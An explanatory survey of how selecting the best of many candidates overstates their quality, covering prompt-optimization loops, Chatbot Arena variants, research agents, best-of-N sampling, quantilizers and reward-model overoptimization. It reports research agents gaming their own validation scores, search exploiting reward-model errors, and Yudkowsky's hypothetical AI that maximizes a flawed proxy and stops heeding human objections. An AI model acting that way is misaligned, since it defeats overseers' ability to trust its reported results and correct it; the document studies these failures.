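Many AI systems improve a prompt or program by proposing changes, scoring them on a set of test questions and keeping those that score well. When researchers recently re-scored the winners on held-out questions, they found that the original scores were too high by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 25. The size of the overstatement depended more on the number of test questions than on the number of candidates.

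### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang provide the most detailed measurements. Each of their loops starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question.", and runs for 20 rounds. In each round, the loop gives the model four questions it got wrong, and the model writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop adopts the best version if it beats the current instruction (the greedy rule). Like most such systems, it scores the versions on the same questions, the selection set, in every round. Hu and Tang then measured true accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

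An instruction's inflation is its selection score minus its held-out accuracy. The overstatement of a gain is the final instruction's inflation minus the starting instruction's. The two can differ a lot in a single run, because 16 questions may happen to be unusually hard or easy for the starting instruction.

Hu and Tang fixed their main hypotheses in advance and ran each condition eight times, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were to identify what type of answer a question calls for (TREC), to identify what a bank's customer wants (Banking77), and to solve grade-school math problems (GSM8K). These are the averages for the greedy rule, in percentage points:

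| Model and task | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 64 questions | Inflation, 256 questions | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With a selection set of 16 questions, the loop's recorded improvement on Banking77 was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set clearly improved the instructions on TREC but not on the other tasks.

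Better models did not remove the problem. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the smallest model, inflation with 16 questions was still 14 to 22 points. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, its reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but its held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 questions, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the held-out gain was 4.6.

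The observed inflation is mostly half to two-thirds, or less, of what the number of candidates alone would predict. A loop tests 80 candidates. If they were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be about 2.43 standard errors too high, which at 50% accuracy is 30 percentage points with 16 questions and 7.6 with 256. The observed inflation is smaller because the candidates share some of their errors and many have no realistic chance of winning. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

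Late-round inflation, averaged over the four settings and measured relative to the starting instruction, was 13.6 points with 16 questions and 1.7 with 256, an eightfold drop. This fits the normal model, in which the overstatement is proportional to e²/√(s² + e²), where e is the noise and s is the spread of true values. Under that model, using sixteen times as many questions should reduce the overstatement by a factor of 4 if the noise is much larger than the real differences, and by a factor of 16 if the noise is much smaller.

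### Predicting the first change

Hu and Tang's own model accounts for errors shared by candidates in the same round. It also accounts for the loop accepting only changes that look like improvements, which increases the overstatement when most changes are harmful. Suppose a new version is truly one standard error worse than the current one. Its measurement error averages zero over all possible tests, but 1.53 standard errors in the 16% of tests where the new version looks better.

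The model used a distribution of true effects from separate pilot runs and an estimate of the noise from each round's scores. For changes adopted in the first round, it predicted that the measured gain would be 9.0 points too high with 16 questions, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256. The actual averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a prediction of 7.0, though this comes from only four adopted changes.

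### Why later changes are harder to accept

After the first adoption, the current instruction's score on the selection set is partly due to luck, and every later candidate has to beat that score. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but answered 12 of the 16 questions correctly. A new version with a true accuracy of 65% must answer at least 13 correctly to replace it, which will happen only 13% of the time if its errors are independent. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

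The results are consistent with lock-in but do not prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gains from changes adopted later in a run were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in a model that assumes fresh questions. In runs that also scored every candidate on held-out questions, the share of candidates that looked better than the current instruction fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten. The share that was actually better fell only from 50% to 16%, but most of these late improvements were too small to distinguish from zero.

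Lock-in can also help when most changes are harmful. In a small test on TREC, with three runs per condition, Hu and Tang drew new selection questions every round. The loops adopted twice as many changes as when they reused the questions, but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

### Stricter rules for accepting changes

If most changes are harmful, it seems sensible to require more than a positive measured gain. The Bayes rule shrinks each measured gain towards μ, the average true effect of a change, and accepts the best candidate only if its adjusted gain is positive. With independent errors, this means accepting when the measured gain exceeds

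−μ · e²/s².

The pilot runs gave μ = −9.4 points and s = 7.1 points for later rounds on TREC with the smallest model. If e is 8 points, the threshold is about 12 points, or two extra correct answers out of 16.

In isolated decisions with 16 fresh questions, this rule did 0.77 points better per decision than the greedy rule, mainly because it accepted a change 8% of the time instead of 44%. Over whole runs with reused questions, however, it finished 2.1 points behind the greedy rule (standard error 1.1). A confirmation split, which picks a candidate on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half, finished 1.6 points behind the greedy rule (standard error 1.2).

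Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the questions may already make the greedy rule cautious. An extra threshold would then prevent fewer mistakes but still reject some real improvements. The Bayes rule also assumes fresh questions, and it did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run. The confirmation split leaves only eight questions in each half, and the confirming half is no longer fresh once the loop has used it to adopt a change.

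Correcting the reported gain was easier than choosing better instructions. Across all the rules, the average reported gain with 16 questions was 10.8 points too high. Shrinking each adopted change's measured lead over the others in its round reduced this average error to 0.7 points. But under the greedy rule, the average for a particular setting could still be off by as much as 8.5 points, because luck in the current instruction's score affects every candidate's measured gain. Scoring the starting and latest instructions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the bias and took a tenth as much computation as the search. The typical error of a single report fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2.

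### Prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang also tested two widely available prompt optimizers, programs that search for better instructions. GEPA uses a language model to study failures and write new versions, then returns the version with the highest validation score. MIPROv2 generates a fixed list of instructions, 16 in this test, and uses validation scores to search among them. For both optimizers, Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions.

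The table shows averages over five runs, in percentage points. GEPA had a budget of 2,250 scored answers. The last column applies the normal model for the best of a group to the optimizer's own candidates.

| Optimizer and task | Validation questions | Candidates | Reported gain | True gain | Overstatement of the gain | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 14.1 |
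| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 91 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 16 proposed | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 16 proposed | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 16 proposed | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 16 proposed | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

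GEPA tests more candidates when each test uses fewer questions, so both the number of candidates and the noise differ between its rows. Going from nine candidates to 91 multiplies the expected maximum error by about 1.7, and going from 256 questions to 16 quadruples the standard error. The prediction is too low for GEPA with 16 questions. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA also uses the validation scores to build its set of candidates, so some selection happens before the final choice.

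Inflation and the overstatement of a gain can differ greatly, as they did for MIPROv2 on TREC. With validation sets of 16 questions, the final program's score was inflated by only 0.2 points, but its gain over the starting program was overstated by 5.5 points, because the starting program had scored about five points below its true accuracy on those sets.

Validating on 256 questions was more precise but did not improve GEPA's true gain, perhaps because it left GEPA with a much narrower search. MIPROv2 had the same proposed instructions with either validation set, and on TREC the larger set doubled its true gain.

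### Reporting the result of a benchmark search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied what developers should report after such a search. They used 11 open models, two search methods, and math and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Each search produced a shortlist of candidates, which they scored on a separate set of questions. Reporting the best score on that set reintroduces the selection problem.

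The alternative, SIREN, splits the separate set into two halves, ten different ways. In each split, one half determines a weight for each candidate and the other supplies the scores. SIREN then averages the results over the ten splits. The best candidate's ordinary score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it.

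The gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points overstates the optimizer's curse because the reference is not the winner's true value. SIREN weights each candidate in proportion to e raised to its score, which lies between 0 and 1. A candidate with 35% accuracy therefore gets only about 5% more weight than one with 30%, and the reference is close to the shortlist's average. The winner's lead over the reference is partly real, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference can reflect the choice of target. They also tested plain sample splitting with a single winner, averaged over ten splits. The ordinary winning score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the result from splitting, and some of that difference arises because choosing with half the data leads to slightly worse choices.

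The choice of target can still change a decision. Zhang and colleagues compared the searched prompts with the default prompt in 176 cases. The ordinary winning score matched the reference on which was better in 109 cases, and SIREN matched it in 167. Some of the disagreements would disappear if a developer planned to use only the best candidate instead of a random draw from the shortlist.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

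The candidates in a search can also be whole models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best. They counted 27 from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. In their simulation, testing 20 variants added about 50 rating points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten.

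LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes gives a benefit of about 11 points. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation of identical variants and gives a bias proportional to √(ln M/n) for M variants with n votes each.

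The normal model gives a similar figure for noise alone. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A rating from 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents then has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 13. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. If noise accounted for only 6 of those points, about 95% of the gain would reflect real differences in how much Arena users like the variants.

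Even the smaller bias can affect the rankings. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069. The difference is within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. This would limit the effect of noise, but a company that tests many variants would still benefit from choosing a truly better one.

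### Research agents

AI research agents search over entire machine learning programs. MLE-bench tests them on past competitions from the website Kaggle, and its medal rate is the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that improving the search raised the medal rate on an easier part of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%.

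A better final choice could have added about as much. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that choosing each final submission in the earlier work by its test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. This gain measures regret, the loss from failing to pick better submissions the agents had already produced, rather than overstatement. It probably exaggerates the regret somewhat, because the test score is noisy too.

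Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe three causes of the gap. The first is selection noise, as when an agent evaluates a program on a random split of the data that happens to favor it. The second is gaming, since agents that report their own validation scores can raise the score without improving the program. The third is faulty evaluation. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores whatever the data, and the search then built on the faulty program. More validation data would reduce the noise but would not correct a gamed score or a bug of this kind.

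AIRA2 divides the labeled data once and gives the agents 80% for training. A separate program, rather than the agents, scores every candidate on another 10%, whose labels the agents cannot see. The final choice uses the remaining 10%, which plays no part in the search.

With this system, AIRA2 reached an average percentile rank among Kaggle entrants of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When agents evaluated their own programs, the averages were 56.8 and 56.3, so the extra two days of search brought no improvement. (The paper's text puts the benefit of the new evaluation at 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these averages imply.)

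This comparison changes several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from less noise and how much from preventing gaming and bugs. In a second comparison, which isolates the effect of reusing data, choosing the final program with the 10% of the data that had guided the search gave almost the same test results as choosing it with the unused 10%. The chosen program's test score was also within about four percentile points of the best available program's. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from unreliable evaluation rather than from agents fitting their programs to the validation data, though they expect such overfitting could become a problem with more computing power.

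Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, ran six research agents for 100 steps on each of 18 tasks, using a shared evaluation system that hid the test data. The agents' average test improvements were 0.13 to 0.19, where 1 is the full range of a task's performance measure. Their validation and test improvements differed by 0.025 to 0.045 on average, or 13% to 30% of the test improvement. The average overstatement should be smaller, because these are absolute differences, which also count runs where the test result was better than the validation result. The improvement measure counts any result below the starting program as zero, which may hide some large failures. The small gaps agree with the compression experiments by Bertran and colleagues, whose research agents also overfit little when they had thousands of validation examples.

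## Does stronger search make the chosen option worse?

When the true values are normally distributed and every candidate's estimate has the same normal noise, widening the search inflates the chosen option's estimate more but also raises its true value on average. With other kinds of error, the chosen option's true value can stop rising or fall as the search widens.

### Poor options with noisy estimates

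Suppose 99% of the proposals a funder receives are ordinary. Their true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and so does the noise in their estimates. The other 1% are all worth −1, and their estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 4. The funder adopts the proposal with the highest estimate. Numerical integration gives these averages:

| Proposals compared | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | How often a poor proposal wins |
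|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | −1.0 | 99% |

As the search widens, the forecast for the chosen proposal keeps rising, but its true value peaks at around 100 proposals. A wide search ends up choosing among proposals with estimates above 5, and about three quarters of those are poor, because a poor proposal is over 300 times as likely as an ordinary one to have an estimate that high.

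Yudkowsky gives a starker example on Arbital. Five actions are each worth $10, estimated with noise of $2, and five others are each worth −$20, estimated with noise of $100. Someone who takes the action with the highest estimate picks a bad one about 90% of the time and loses $17 on average, compared with $5 for picking at random.

*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates a trader who decides when to sell a stock using forecasts that are noisier for later dates. As the trader looks at more dates, average profit falls, eventually below the profit from selling on a random date. A Bayesian trader who allows for the noise and assumes that profit has a single smooth peak earns more with more forecasts, even though none of the curves this trader considers exactly matches the true one.

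### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with errors in the goal itself. He combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and calls the result Goodhart's curse. Suppose people care about V but give an AI a proxy for it, U. Even if U is an unbiased estimate of V for each outcome, an AI that maximizes U will tend to choose outcomes where U is higher than V. A more powerful AI searches more outcomes, so it can find smaller flaws in U. An AI that improves a plan step by step, without listing every outcome, will also move toward outcomes where U is too high.

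An option can fall short of its forecast and still be much better than one chosen without optimizing, so the overstatement alone does not show that this search is harmful. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with an example in which U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated. In that case, choosing the highest U is the best available strategy and will probably yield a very high V.

Goodhart's curse therefore requires that the outcomes with the very highest U have low V. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has convincingly worked out when this happens. His example is an AI that developers train to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. The proxy works for ordinary outcomes, since making people truly happy produces more smiles than usual. But the AI could produce the most smiles by filling space with microscopic smiley faces, which have no value, and making people happy would produce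 only a tiny fraction as many.

One proposed remedy is to make the AI uncertain about its goal and cautious where its uncertainty is high. Yudkowsky replies that uncertainty about a formally defined goal differs from the gap between that goal and what people want. Suppose developers define the goal through facts about human brains. An AI that knows little about brains will pay attention when people object to its actions. Once it has studied brains in detail, it may conclude that the definition favors giving everyone heroin and stop treating objections as evidence about its goal. The error in the definition remains even after the AI's uncertainty is gone. An AI cautious enough to avoid every such error might never act.

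### Errors that repeated measurement does not remove

Penalties for sampling noise have the same limitation. They shrink in proportion to 1/√m because averaging m observations reduces random error, but systematic errors recur in every observation and remain in the average. Suppose an examiner overrates long answers by ten points. Averaging a thousand marks leaves the ten-point error unchanged and narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Multiplying the tiny standard error by √(2 ln N) does not fix this, and neither does testing the winner on new questions if the same examiner marks them.

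Language models provide many examples, because developers often score their outputs with a reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people prefer. A reward model usually gives the same output the same score every time, so developers learn nothing about its error by scoring an output again. But the error varies across outputs, and a search over them tends to select those that the reward model overrates.

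Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimized outputs against a proxy and tracked the gold score. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, then declines as optimization continues.

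*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports from the same experiments that larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, while the size of the model being optimized made little difference across the two sizes tested. Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for the amount of training data. The 2026 follow-up therefore examines how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support, whatever method developers use to learn from them.

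*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward may change as search gets stronger: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The paper calls the turning point in the rise-and-fall case the hacking threshold.

### How best-of-N sampling can fail

Best-of-N sampling is one of the simplest searches. The base model writes N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the method's regret, which is how far its average true reward falls below that of any policy π* that gives good responses.

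Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model over the base model's responses, and let R be the largest possible reward. The coverage coefficient C measures how far π* departs from the base policy π₀:

C = Σ π*(y) · π*(y)/π₀(y).

C measures how many times more likely π* is than the base model to give a response, averaged over the responses π* gives. A low C means good coverage. If the base model answers a question correctly 5% of the time and π* is the same model restricted to correct answers, C is 20.

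Apart from a constant factor, and for N above roughly C · ln(R/ε), the regret of best-of-N sampling is at most

R · C · ln(R/ε)/N + √N · ε.

The part that falls with N comes from drawing too few responses to find a good one, and the part that grows as √N comes from errors in the reward model. Best-of-N sampling can return a response only if it appears among the N draws, so by the union bound, it returns any given response with at most N times its probability under the base model. The average squared error of the returned response is therefore at most Nε², and the average error is at most √N·ε.

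For example, suppose C is 10, ε is 0.01 and R is 1. Leaving out the constants and the logarithm, the bound is about:

| N | Too few draws | Reward-model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The √N growth can happen. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score of 1, and the reward model scores every other response correctly. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns a worthless response about 1% of the time, best-of-10,000 about 63%, and best-of-100,000 almost always. Huang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For a given N and ε, there is a problem with good coverage on which the regret is at least about √N · ε, up to logarithmic factors.

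The best N is roughly (R · C · ln(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about

(R · C · ε² · ln(R/ε))^(1/3).

With a well-chosen N, the bound on best-of-N sampling's regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), and provably no choice of N improves on that power in general. Every method has a regret of at least ¼√C · ε on some problem, but this lower limit shrinks faster as ε falls, in proportion to ε. A more accurate reward model therefore helps best-of-N sampling less than it could help an ideal method.

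Best-of-N sampling does better if π* is never more than some number C∞ times as likely as the base model to give any response. The regret from drawing too few samples then shrinks exponentially as N grows, and with N of about C∞ · ln(R/ε) the total regret is close to √C∞ · ε. When answers are either right or wrong and π* is the base model restricted to right answers, C∞ equals C, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly as good as any method.

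### Pessimism that does not depend on N

In best-of-N sampling, N controls both how many responses the system examines and how far it departs from the base model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm they call inference-time pessimism, which has its own setting, β, for caution:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max((score − λ)/β, 0) over the responses is exactly 1.
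3. Give each response the weight w = max((score − λ)/β, 0). Responses below the cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight rises in proportion to the score.
4. Go through another set of N responses in order, accepting each with probability w/W, where W = (R − λ)/β is the largest possible weight. Return the first accepted response, or one spare draw if the system accepts none.

Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, so the algorithm returns a response from the top fifth, and the highest-scoring responses are ten times as likely as under the base model. Drawing a million responses instead of a thousand makes the cutoff more precise but hardly moves it. With best-of-N sampling, the same increase would move the choice from roughly the top thousandth of responses to the top millionth.

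The weights maximize a lower bound on the true reward. Let C(p) be the coverage coefficient of any policy p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of the reward model under p is at most √C(p) · ε, and this is never more than

β · C(p)/2 + ε²/(2β).

Subtracting this from the average score gives a lower bound on the policy's average true reward. Only the part with C(p) depends on the policy, so the algorithm maximizes the average score minus β · C(p)/2. As with other lower bounds, the regret against π* is at most the error in the estimate for π* plus its penalty:

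√C · ε + β · C/2 + ε²/(2β).

With β = ε/√C, the bound is 2√C · ε, which matches the limit for any method, apart from a constant. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.06. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for the sampled version has the same form, with unspecified constants.

The penalty does not contain N because the average error depends on which responses the policy favors and by how much, not on how many responses the system drew. N only has to be large enough to approximate the weights, which requires somewhat more than R/β draws, and the guarantee holds for every larger N. But developers usually don't know C or ε, so in practice they have to tune β.

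Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on several benchmarks, including the math problems in GSM8K. They generated about 20,000 responses to each problem and drew smaller samples from these. The table compares the two methods on GSM8K with N = 8,192, using a small reward model (OASST, 1.4 billion parameters) and the largest one they tried (ArmoRM). The figures are percentage changes relative to the base model's accuracy, not percentage points.

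| Base model | Best-of-N, OASST | Pessimism, OASST | Best-of-N, ArmoRM | Pessimism, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the small reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses was worse than taking one at random, and pessimism prevented the loss. With the large reward model, the pessimistic method did slightly worse than best-of-N sampling, and clearly worse for Mistral-7B. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N sampling. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed about equally, as the theory predicts for answers that are either right or wrong.

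### Measuring how hard a search pushes

The number of candidates is one measure of search strength, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model is another. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N sampling makes a response that beats a fraction u of the base model's responses N · u^(N−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the returned responses gives a divergence of

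D = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The divergence is only 3.6 for N = 100 and 12.8 for a million. Whether such a search is dangerous depends on what we know about the reward model's errors over the base model's responses. The last three columns give the largest possible average overstatement under different assumptions, each with the relevant scale of error set to 1:

| N | Divergence D | Sub-Gaussian error, √(2D) | Known root-mean-square error, N/√(2N − 1) | Known average size of error, N |
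|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 71 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 5.1 | 707 | 1,000,000 |

These growth rates match the earlier ones for errors with different tails. The √N in Huang and colleagues' bound comes from assuming only a known root-mean-square error, so it is a worst case that many reward models may not approach.

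Divergence is also unreliable for comparing different search methods. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, an online summary of Gao and colleagues' work, reports that reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same amount of optimization. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

### Quantilizers

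Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a search that directly limits its own strength. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea with the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. A quantilizer uses a proxy to rank actions from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions people take, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

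A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the hidden damage from an action is never negative, the quantilizer's average damage is at most 1/q times the base average. Suppose the base distribution is people's actions, which cause $10 of hidden damage on average. Picking from the top 1% (q = 0.01) then causes at most $1,000 on average, however the damage is spread across actions. Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit, but unlike the quantilizer's, it rises if the system draws more actions.

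Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when the guarantee holds. If we know only that the base distribution has a limited average hidden cost, no strategy has a better worst case than a quantilizer with a suitable q. This result requires a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of $1,000 and half have a hidden cost of $1,000. The average is zero, but a quantilizer may pick only from the harmful half. If hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

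Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks. Ordinary optimizers exploited the flawed proxy in all three, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, a hopping robot with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Learning from samples of human play also adds errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

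Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrive at nearly the same rule for language models. They judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response is truly better than one from the base model. Let ε now be the share of random pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. In best-of-N sampling, reward-model error lowers the win rate by at most about N · ε. If the system instead picks at random from the top 1/M of its N responses, the reduction is at most about M · ε + 1/N. With ε = 0.1% and M = 20, this bound is about two percentage points for any large N, while the bound for best-of-1,000 is 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

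By this standard, best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, to within a logarithmic factor. This differs from Huang and colleagues' result because they use a different measure. A disastrous response can greatly lower the average reward, but it can lose only one comparison. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N sampling to remain dominant where developers can tune N, because their own rule also needs tuning.

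### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Limiting divergence from the base model gives little protection if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning with a penalty on this divergence, a standard way to train language models. It proves that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence.

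Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A policy can copy the base model except for one response in 100,000, which it replaces with one whose error is about a million. This raises the average score by 10, with a divergence from the base model of only about 0.00016. The average true value stays almost the same because so few responses change. If the errors were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.018 standard deviations.

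Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a system that picks at random among responses whose score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the base model's average. An extremely high score is then almost always due to an extreme error and carries almost no information about quality. If the tail of the error is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit. Independent errors can therefore make a search useless, but the result is worse than a random choice only if errors tend to inflate the scores of bad options more than those of good ones, as in the example of the funder.

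Kwa and colleagues also examined two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal in most of their tests, though one test with random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the base model was very unlikely to write it. Training a model to produce it 1% of the time would add a divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although the experiments measured scores, not errors. The paper's favorable results also require errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues expect this to fail in practice. They conclude that the divergence penalty alone cannot explain why this kind of training has worked.

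### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The methods of Huang and colleagues and of Sriraman and Block limit the whole distribution of responses, without identifying which high scores are likely to be mistakes. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and penalize each response separately. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its prediction error tends to be larger for unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the score.

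They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the small OASST reward model, drawing up to 512 answers to each question. The network that detects unusual responses learned only from GSM8K. The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
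| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, where the reward model was less reliable, the best method was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical answer. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also didn't follow the required format, so some of the improvement may come from favoring correctly formatted answers.

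At N = 512 on GSM8K, raising the penalty's weight in the combined score from 0.2 to 0.8 raised accuracy from 72.5% to 81.0%. Yu and colleagues kept the weight fixed as N grew, but the deduction could still grow because a larger search may reach stranger responses, which receive larger penalties.
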